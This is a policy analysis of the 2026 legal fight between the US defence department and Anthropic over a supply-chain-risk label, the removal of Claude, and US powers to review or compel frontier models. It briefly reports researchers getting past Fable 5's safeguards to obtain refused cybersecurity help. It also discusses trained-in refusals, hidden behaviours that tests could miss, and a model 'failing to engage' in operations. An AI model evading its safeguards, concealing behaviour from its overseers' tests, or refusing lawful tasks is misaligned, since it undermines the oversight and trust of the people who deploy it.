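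On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the disagreement as being about whether the department or a private company should decide what AI tools can safely do. She did not try to settle that question, and she left the department free to stop buying Claude.

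On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation did not meet the terms of Section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, because an open argument about contract terms was not sabotage. Michael had written the risk assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic, although the department's rules gave that job to the under secretary for intelligence.

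The government's explanation had also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it in the middle of an operation. A week later he described only the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin did reject Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case (order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage the military's AI supply during a war to spare one company a financial loss.

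On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to do certain things, whatever the company's motive. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he wrote that the department reasonably worried that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop hostile acts such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company that openly built safety limits into its product.

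| Issue | Judge Lin, on Section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, on FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the department act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did it properly consider milder measures? | No | A "clean break" was reasonable |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The two courts could disagree about motive because the laws are worded differently. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive on Anthropic's part, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. But the courts also drew opposite conclusions from similar facts. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the department could not have been punishing Anthropic for its opinions, because it had kept seeking the company's business after Anthropic had spent years advocating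 them publicly. Lin thought officials would not have kept negotiating with a company they believed might sabotage their systems.

Both courts have a point on the technical question. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could change a model after delivery. But Anthropic could train a limit into the next version, and the department's tests might miss it. For example, if a model behaved badly on one prompt in 100,000, a test of 1,000 random prompts would have a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. Lin answered that any supplier could do the same, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models of this kind.

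The Washington ruling matters more in practice, because it allows the department to keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November, the government asked the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

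The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's August ruling in California. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, published after the D.C. Circuit's decision, reported no further action in the California case beyond a permanent injunction in Anthropic's favour. The government had appealed against the temporary order of March, but both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

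### Seven months to remove Claude

The removal was a kind of unplanned experiment. The department took away a model its staff relied on, and outsiders could see roughly how long replacing it took.

The chief information officer's 180-day deadline passed on 1 September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. The department confirmed on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The removal took 214 days, about a fifth longer than planned.

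The 90% figure is hard to interpret because Michael did not say how he measured it. For example, if nine out of ten systems had moved but the tenth handled half of all requests, the move would be 90% complete by number of systems but only 50% complete by number of requests.

Michael also said that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". But several people told the BBC that the department had used Claude for intelligence and for military operations against Iran until the week before its October announcement. They also described Claude as part of Maven, according to the BBC's report, which the Guatemalan newspaper Prensa Libre published in Spanish. Both accounts could be true if most Maven users had switched while a few tasks still ran on Claude. Michael had a reason to make the change sound easy, though, and some of the BBC's sources were contractors or former officials who may not have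 known about every system.

The war with Iran made the removal harder because the department was relying in combat on a supplier it had formally called a security risk. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, the day after the ban. Analysts used Maven to organise satellite images and drone video, then gave them to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. One source said that staff had used Anthropic's models, including Mythos, throughout the dispute.

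This shows that the department could not easily do without Claude at short notice, but not that Claude was irreplaceable. Changing a working system during a war is risky even when the replacement is just as good. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, a former defence official, told the BBC that such models were not "plug and play" and could be hard to remove once built into a larger system. Maven's users had built many prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). These had to be rebuilt or retested for each new model.

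Joe Saunders, who runs a security company that works for the government, said in March that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, but the department finished in seven. It may have waived some of the usual checks, as Hegseth's January memorandum allowed, or the estimate may have been too pessimistic. Some contracts with other suppliers were also already in place.

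The Treasury said that about 100 of its engineers had used Anthropic's products for coding and had switched "easily", according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. The State Department's chatbot already ran on several models, so removing one did not leave its staff without a tool. It was unclear whether two NASA chatbots had any substitute ready. These civilian examples suggest that the difficulty of changing models depends heavily on how deeply an agency has built one into its work and whether it already has another.

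The department replaced Claude with products from other companies, and nobody has reported that it used a model of its own, even in wartime.

### What users said of the replacements

Opinions of the replacements changed between March and September, but they came from different people. In March, staff and contractors told Military Times that Claude was better than the alternatives, and one contractor said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. An official said that some colleagues had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Some users were delaying the switch, hoping the two sides would settle. A senior official agreed that developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code, but thought they should not have relied on a single tool.

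In September Michael said that Maven's users preferred the replacements, but he was comparing new versions of ChatGPT with a product the department was removing. If Maven used an older version of Claude, its users might have liked a newer one just as much. They had also had six months to get used to the change.

He also praised Grok's speed, but speed alone is not a good measure of usefulness. Suppose one model answers in 10 seconds and is right 80% of the time, while another takes 30 seconds and is right 95% of the time. If an analyst needs 10 minutes to find and fix each mistake, the faster model takes an average of 130 seconds per question, including corrections, and the slower one takes 60. These figures are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for any of the department's models.

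Without performance data, outsiders cannot tell whether military work got better or worse after the change. They also cannot tell whether the removal took seven months because Claude was unusually good or because any model would have been hard to remove. Too much else changed at the same time, including the war, the available models and the staff's experience with AI. A proper test would give both models the same tasks and have people judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The department may already have much of this information from its own approval tests.

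### Who should set the limits

The department mainly argues that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. Commanders also need to know before an operation that their tools will work. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an important supplier keeps control over lawful uses. He was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump.

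Anthropic's best reply is that refusing to sell something is not a veto. The department knew about the limits in advance and could choose another supplier. At the hearing in Washington, Anthropic's lawyer said the government could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Makers of military equipment also set limits on its safe use. However, a pilot can exceed an aircraft's speed limit in an emergency, but a soldier cannot override a refusal that is built into a model. The comparison therefore fits Anthropic's contractual limits better than any limits it might train into Claude.

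Changing suppliers is also difficult. Claude had no publicly known substitute on the classified networks at first, and replacing it took seven months. If every leading company insisted on the same limits, the department could not buy a frontier model without them, and a few executives would in effect be making policy. This concern was plausible, because OpenAI said that several other companies generally shared its red lines. But only nine weeks after the ban, eight companies had agreed to supply classified networks for lawful operational use.

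Anthropic and its supporters argue that companies need to set some limits because the law has not kept up with the technology. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil-liberties groups, argued in a brief supporting Anthropic that existing law is inadequate for AI surveillance. American agencies can buy some personal data that they would need a warrant to demand. In 2021, for example, the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it bought location data from people's phones without a warrant.

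A lack of staff used to limit what an agency could do with such data. If an analyst needed two hours to profile one person, profiling a million people would take 1,000 analysts about a year. If a model could do each profile for a dollar, the job would cost $1 million. It would be much easier than before, and might be just as legal.

The government can reply that Congress and the courts, not a supplier, should fix gaps in the law. Companies may define "mass surveillance" too broadly and block legitimate work, such as tracing a foreign spy's American contacts. This is a good argument against leaving the definition to Anthropic, but it does not rule out a written limit like the one the department accepted with OpenAI three days after the ban. The department also said it had no interest in such surveillance, which makes its refusal to agree to a limit with Anthropic harder to explain, unless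 it cared mainly about the precedent.

The argument over weapons is more about reliability than law. Anthropic knows how Claude was trained and how it tends to fail, so it has good reason to warn customers about uses it thinks are unsafe. The department knows much more about combat, including how often tired or frightened people make mistakes. It might reasonably prefer an imperfect machine in situations where people may not be able to react in time, such as an attack by many missiles at once. Both sides' knowledge is relevant to whether such a weapon would be safe, but a company can decline to take part without first winning that argument.

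Even someone who thinks the department should set the rules could object to the designation. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, who both served under President Biden, told the D.C. Circuit that the designation would discourage companies from building safeguards. National Law Review warned that under the court's reading, even a software company that can cut off customers for not paying might count as a supply-chain risk.

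The government's best answer is that ending its own contract would have left Claude in its contractors' products, where it could still affect a military system. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors, and she found no sign that officials had properly considered them.

Making models easier to replace could avoid some of this conflict. Wei and Shu suggest that the military should own the software that determines which model gets each task, which rules apply and when a person must approve the result. The military could then replace a commercial model with another model. Wei and Shu also want it to plan for working without any model if a supplier withdraws or fails certification.

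The paper is a conceptual proposal for its authors' own design and contains no experiments. A system like this might have made Claude easier to remove from Maven, and the State Department's experience with several models suggests the same. However, it would cost more because the department would have to keep at least two models approved and tested for each important task, and it would not help if all the suitable models refused the same request.

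## What the US government can compel, and its review of unreleased models

The US government has several legal powers over AI companies, but there is no public case of it using one to take a model from its maker. In 2026 it mainly used them to block activities, such as foreigners' access to a model. They are less useful for obtaining a model that a company wants to keep.

An agency might want to see a model (to know that it exists and roughly what it can do), test it by setting it tasks, use it in operations on real intelligence or military plans, or hold the weights and run it without the company. Having one kind of access does not guarantee the others. Officials who have only read a company's test scores have seen a model but not tested it. The Department of Defense had copies of Claude on its classified networks, but its contract still ruled out two uses.

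### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to let the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the Act's main provision contains two different powers.

Agencies regularly use their power to make companies fill defence orders, including orders for software, before any others. Applied to Claude, this power would give the military priority access to the same product everyone else gets, but not a better model or looser terms. A priority order for chips or cloud computing might help the department more, because it is short of computing infrastructure.

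The broader power lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of contracts by any company he finds capable. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. The government used the allocation power to ration metals such as copper during the Korean War, and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, found that presidents had barely used it in between, so few precedents show how far it goes.

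When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026, he might have wanted either Claude without its contractual limits or a retrained Claude. Removing the limits would have needed no engineering, because the department already had the model. The government could argue that it wanted the same product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that it did not sell Claude without those limits to anyone, so this would be a new product. Rozenshtein thinks the law's broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government.

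An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some agencies believe they can compel a company to supply things it does not normally make, but Baker argues that Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly in the law. A Commerce Department regulation also lets companies reject priority orders for items they do not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. The government's best argument is that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

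The closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015–16 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request. The FBI relied on a much vaguer law than the government would use against an AI company, so the government would start from a stronger position. But Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining would make it express values it rejects, which might violate the First Amendment. Courts have not decided whether training a model counts as speech.

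An unreleased model would raise a different problem. It already exists, so the government would not be asking the company to build anything. But the company supplies it to nobody, which seems to fit the regulation's exception. The allocation power might still cover the model, and even its weights, but this is only a possible reading of the statute.

Title VII of the act also lets the government demand information. President Biden used it in a 2023 order that made AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. President Trump later rescinded that order. A similar new order would let officials see a model before release, but not test or use it.

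Hegseth never carried out his threat. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, the administration had apparently dropped it by 27 February in favour of the supply-chain-risk designation. A company that defied a formal order would risk criminal penalties, so it would probably comply under protest and ask a court to block the order within days. When Hegseth made the threat, Congress had extended the act only through September 2026, so any order after that would need a further extension.

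### The export-control order of 12 June

Export controls normally stop sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge from reaching foreigners. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied them to two of Anthropic's AI models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. His letter to the company required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

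Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The government acted after reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do cybersecurity work it was supposed to refuse. Officials also worried that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use the models. Anthropic replied that other companies' models could already do the same things.

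The letter reportedly relied on the Export Control Reform Act and on rules about foreign military-intelligence users, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The government never published the letter. This was an awkward way to apply the law because such controls usually target a particular use, such as building a weapon, rather than a whole online service.

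The government lifted the order in stages. On 26 June it let selected partners and their foreign employees use the models again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and public access returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.

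The promise about future models may be the most important result for who has access. The government had used a power to block two models, and it gained some say over later ones. The agreement is private, so "coordinate" could mean anything from a phone call to full testing.

However, export controls cannot supply a model to anyone, and they can hurt the government's own side, as when some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that government users in allied countries lost both models without warning, and argue that access to the best models has become a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days. For an allied army, this risk differs from a company's refusal because even a willing supplier may have to cut off access.

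According to a leaked version, the letter named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not their successors. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* says some reports suggest that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June without facing any controls. If so, Anthropic's foreign employees may have been free to use the newer model while the order barred them from the older ones.

### The contract rules in NSPM-11

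The White House memorandum of 5 June, known as NSPM-11, applies to models that the government already uses or wants to buy. It bars companies from blocking, disabling or degrading an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially changing it without approval. National security agencies must enforce this rule through "contractual clauses or other means".

Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" against the memorandum's policies. An agency can end a contract "for default", because the supplier has broken it, or "for convenience". The convenience option makes the rule powerful because the government does not have to prove that the supplier did anything wrong.

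An agency that still needs a supplier can grant a waiver of up to a year. The agency's head must report the waiver to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The listed reasons for a waiver include urgent operations, sharing intelligence about threats, and testing. An agency could therefore keep testing a company's models after ending that company's operational contracts. The memorandum does not specify whether an agency can grant a second waiver when the first expires.

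It is unclear which companies would break the rule. The law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets the rule as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. But Anthropic could not change or shut down a copy of Claude after delivering it, so its installed models already met the technical requirement, if that requirement is read narrowly. OpenAI's arrangement might fit less well, because OpenAI provides its model through the cloud and runs its own safety software. The government could respond that it approved that software when it signed the contract.

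The memorandum also required the department to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The update could affect any contract that relies on department policy to determine when a human must be in control.

A presidential memorandum such as NSPM-11 gives orders to agencies, not to companies. A company with no government contracts has nothing to lose under it, and even a supplier can stop selling to the government. The memorandum makes the department's access to models it already has more secure, but the department cannot use it to obtain a model that a company will not sell.

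### Thirty days before release

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, deals with unreleased models. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires officials to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the NSA then decides which ones are "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which companies could ask whether a model under development was covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that would get it early.

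Trump had called off the signing of an earlier draft in May, hours before the ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their competition with China, according to Just Security, a law and policy website. That draft reportedly allowed 90 days for the review, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on LessWrong. The final order allows up to 30 days.

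The 30 days are counted back from the date a company gives the model to its other trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. If partners received a model eight weeks before the public, the government could have it about 12 weeks before. The order makes this access subject to rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and "use". A company could therefore let the NSA test a model without letting anyone use it for intelligence work.

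Testing a model can overlap with using it. When government testers tried Mythos on classified networks, they evaluated the model and also learned about weaknesses in the networks that they could repair. Such a test may be worth more to the NSA than many ordinary uses of a chatbot.

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished, but would not publish it. The tests and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended a White House briefing on 4 August or heard about it.

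By these accounts, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. The government would keep submitted models in high-security environments, log all access to them, and limit the company's own employees' use of them during the review. A company that relies on its newest model for research would lose a lot by giving it up for a month, so it has a reason to submit the model as late as possible.

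The framework does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). One source told Axios that the system depended on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces". The system therefore has little influence over Chinese developers.

The government had some early access before the order. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These agreements did not include all frontier companies.

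The government's need to ask for access is only weak evidence that companies have the best models. An agency with a better model of its own would still want to know what criminals and foreign spies could soon do with a commercial one.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to four layers of checks on frontier models: internal controls, a team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the process.

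The accord covers models "during training and deployment", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, so it could apply to a model the company never releases to the public. But the auditors report to the company's board, not the government, and the accord itself gives no agency a right to see, test or use anything.

The agreement also has no penalties, and it does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* notes. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories accepted that turning the commitments into law might eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms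 as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the administration's approach a de facto licensing system. He works for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, which published his full argument as *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He thinks several steps together created this system, though he accepts that no single step did.

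Conner's argument depends on the order of events. On 2 June Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. In his view, the government was now setting the standards, choosing who got early access and deciding when the public could have a model. OpenAI had agreed to wait, but it knew that the government had just forced a competitor to withdraw its models.

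Some people on the right agree with him. In June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the supposedly voluntary programme as an involuntary system of approval. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks pre-release review is reasonable in principle. She objects that the process had no published criteria or deadlines, and no legal basis beyond pressure on companies that found it easier to comply than to resist.

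Participation is legally voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without a statute, and that courts would have stopped any attempt. The Congressional Research Service also says the order stops short of licensing, and warns that the order's review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not think this kind of government access should become "the long-term default". It still presented cooperating as the best way to get the model to more people.

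A company may legally refuse the review, but if it does, it cannot be confident that its next product will stay on the market. According to the Atlantic Council, an unnamed White House official told Politico that the government turned to export controls only after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. This suggests that officials will compel companies if they think persuasion has failed. No case has become public of a large American company openly declining the review and then releasing its model without trouble, which would be a clearer test of whether a company can safely refuse.

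Licensing matters less for defence access than for the companies' other customers. A licence determines whether a company may release a model, but it does not give the Department of Defense a contract, a copy or permission to use the model.

### The NSA's reported review

On 6 December VandeHei reported in Axios that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the process to "a secret regulatory regime".

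These claims rest on unnamed sources. VandeHei did not say which models were rejected or when, or explain what rejection meant. The public may already have known about some of them, since the government had openly pulled back Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and delayed GPT-5.6. The news would then be that it had also rejected models the public had never heard of. His sources may also have wanted to show that government oversight was working, and his article calls the approach "smart, proactive thinking".

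Even so, the report is plausible. The June order let the NSA's director decide which models were covered, and Anthropic had promised to coordinate on its future models. In the cryptography episode, Anthropic and OpenAI promptly told the government what their unreleased models had found. VandeHei adds that the NSA is the only federal agency with enough skilled staff to test the best models properly.

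Such a review could give the government an advantage over the public if the NSA blocked a model's release but kept its own access. VandeHei does not report that this has happened. Even with that access, the NSA would still depend on the company unless it had a copy of the weights.

### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March. The model is better at hacking than anything on sale, and the staff start using it for research. The company plans to give it to trusted partners on 1 August and to the public in October.

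If the company joined the voluntary framework and used the whole 30 days, the government would get access on 2 July. By then the company would have had the model to itself for 123 days. It could ask the NSA earlier whether the model was covered, since the order mentions models "under development". But it would not have to, and officials reportedly prefer versions that are close to launch.

Now suppose that the company decides never to release the model and sells only a weaker one. There is then no release date from which to count back 30 days. The company might still tell the government, but none of the powers used in 2026 would clearly make it do so:

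| Power | See it | Test it | Use it in operations | Hold the weights | Would it reach the internal model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: information | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, if a new order covered it |
| Defense Production Act: priority orders | As a customer | As a customer | Yes, ahead of others | No | Probably not |
| Defense Production Act: allocation | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Unclear |
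| Export controls | No | No | No | No | Could bar foreign staff from using it |
| NSPM-11 | No | No | Protects existing use | Only if a contract provides a copy | No |
| 30-day framework | Yes | Yes | Not clearly | No | Only if the company offers it |
| White House Accord | No | No | No | No | Only through the company's own checks |
| NSA's reported review | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

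Export controls could do the most immediate damage to the company. According to the America First Policy Institute, more than half of the researchers at the top AI companies are foreign nationals, so an order like the one in June could stop much of the staff from using the model. But Lutnick could not name a model in a letter if he did not know it existed. Officials would have to learn of it from the company, an employee or a leak, which is how the public first learned of Mythos. The institute says the government has no information about some developers' work, including that of Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model.

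The institute, which is allied with Trump, calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". It worries that a foreign spy could steal a model the US government had never seen. Its simplest proposal is to make clear that the voluntary framework covers any model at least as good as the company's previous best, whether or not the company plans to release it. It also suggests that the president could require companies to hand over such models for testing, or to report regularly on what their internal models can do.

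Compulsory testing would be a lot of work. If five companies each reached a new internal best every two months, the government would receive 30 models a year. With 30 days for each, it would have two or three under review at any time, and the companies might lose some use of their best models while they waited. Regular reports would be much less work, and Biden's use of the Defense Production Act is a precedent for requiring them. However, the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would create a target for attackers. Officials could also use reports only to learn about a model, and would still need the company's agreement or a new law to test it.

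## Proposals and forecasts of a government-run frontier project

The US government could take over frontier AI development instead of asking companies for access to their best models. One well-known forecaster expects this by 2028, and a congressional commission has recommended something close to it. By late 2026 the government had not publicly done so, although it was setting up more modest arrangements with the companies.

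### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known forecast of a government-run project is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected companies to approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at nearly all intellectual work, and soon afterwards superintelligence, which would be far more capable. He thought the government would not leave their development to a startup, any more than it would have let Uber "just improvise" the atomic bomb.

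In his account, frightening demonstrations, such as an AI that hacks critical systems, change the mood in Washington. The leading companies then merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress pays for an enormous computing site. He did not think this required outright nationalisation. The companies might form a joint venture with the big cloud providers and work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

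| Step | His date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington becomes alarmed | 2026–27 | Largely happened |
| Leading companies merge | By 2028 | They still compete |
| Congress provides trillions of dollars | By 2028 | Nothing on this scale |
| A few hundred researchers move to a secure site | By 2028 | No public sign |
| Democracies form a coalition | By 2028 | None; allied users briefly lost two American models in June |

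Dubach's blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* scored the predictions in May 2026. It found that most of the technology and infrastructure predictions had come true or were on course, but most of the political ones had not. These scores are provisional because some deadlines are still years away.

The events of 2026 partly test Aschenbrenner's reasoning. Anthropic's Mythos found weaknesses in classified networks within hours, which is the kind of demonstration he had in mind. Officials responded by supervising the companies more closely, through export controls, early testing and a voluntary accord, but did not merge them. Aschenbrenner could answer that later demonstrations will be more alarming. His prediction that national security officials would get "very heavily involved" in "one form or another" was also broad, and is arguably right already. He had a financial interest too, since he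 launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

Forecasts like this can't establish whether a secret project already exists. Aschenbrenner assumed the government did not have one in 2024, but he gave no evidence about classified work. Dubach could only score public events, so his scorecard might look the same even if a few hundred researchers had secretly moved to a secure site.

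In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that a classified AI track is now permanently separating from the commercial one. He cites the Department of Defense's break with Anthropic as a visible sign of this, but the department replaced Claude with other companies' models. Grogan also expects governments to rely on models with freely available weights. These mostly come from companies, so even his classified track would start from commercial technology.

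### How large a national project could be

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its first recommendation. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. It recommended that Congress fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the secretary of defense give AI goods a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority levels for defence orders. Although its name suggests a government-run project, the programme would have paid companies to go faster, without necessarily replacing them.

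Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for Epoch AI what such a project could train by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would pool private computing power and spend 0.8% of GDP, or about $244 billion a year, the share that the Apollo Moon programme took at its peak. A fifth of the money would go on things other than hardware, and each year a dollar would buy 30% more computing. After three years of spending, a 100-day run would use:

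Training compute = 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

Here 2.2 × 10^10 is the operations per second that a dollar of chips provides in 16-bit arithmetic. The factor of 2 accounts for the faster speed of 8-bit arithmetic, and 0.4 is the share of peak speed achieved. A second method, based on the trend in Nvidia's sales, gave 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Berg and Ho's headline figure is 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 500 times the largest training run known when they wrote.

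It is also 80 times the assumed 2026 frontier run in the earlier example. If the companies' runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach about 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP in 2027. The national project's run would then be 16 times larger, a lead of about 20 months at that growth rate.

The industry's capital spending has since reached nearly $1 trillion a year, about four times the $244 billion, although the larger figure also covers buildings and spending in other countries. A government with an Apollo-sized budget would be bidding for chips against richer buyers.

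Most of a government project's advantage would therefore have to come from pooling what the companies already have. In December 2025, the five leading developers together used 3.6 times as much compute as OpenAI, the largest of them. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the gain from a merger would be equal to nine or ten months of growth. Berg and Ho put the gain from pooling alone at about a year. But if the merged project used all those chips for training, none would be left to serve the customers whose payments help finance the industry.

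Berg and Ho estimated what is physically possible, assuming ample money and political support. They did not predict that a project would happen. They warned that a sudden rush for chips would raise prices and that developers need time for experiments before a very large training run. A war over Taiwan could also cut off the chip supply. Power seemed less of a problem, because gas plants planned for 2027 could provide the 7.4 gigawatts needed.

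A project on this scale could not be kept secret, because its budget would be three times the national intelligence budget request and a single site would draw more power than New York City does on average.

### Arguments about a single project

The research organisation Forethought carefully compares one project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It tentatively concludes that centralising would do more harm than good, but stresses that it could easily be wrong.

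Aschenbrenner's main argument for centralising is security. One project has fewer systems to defend, and the government could vet the staff and guard the buildings. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. Forethought replies that the government could help several companies at once. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to form partnerships with willing companies, and these partnerships might include vetting staff and protecting data centres. A single project would also be a more tempting target, and Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its military security.

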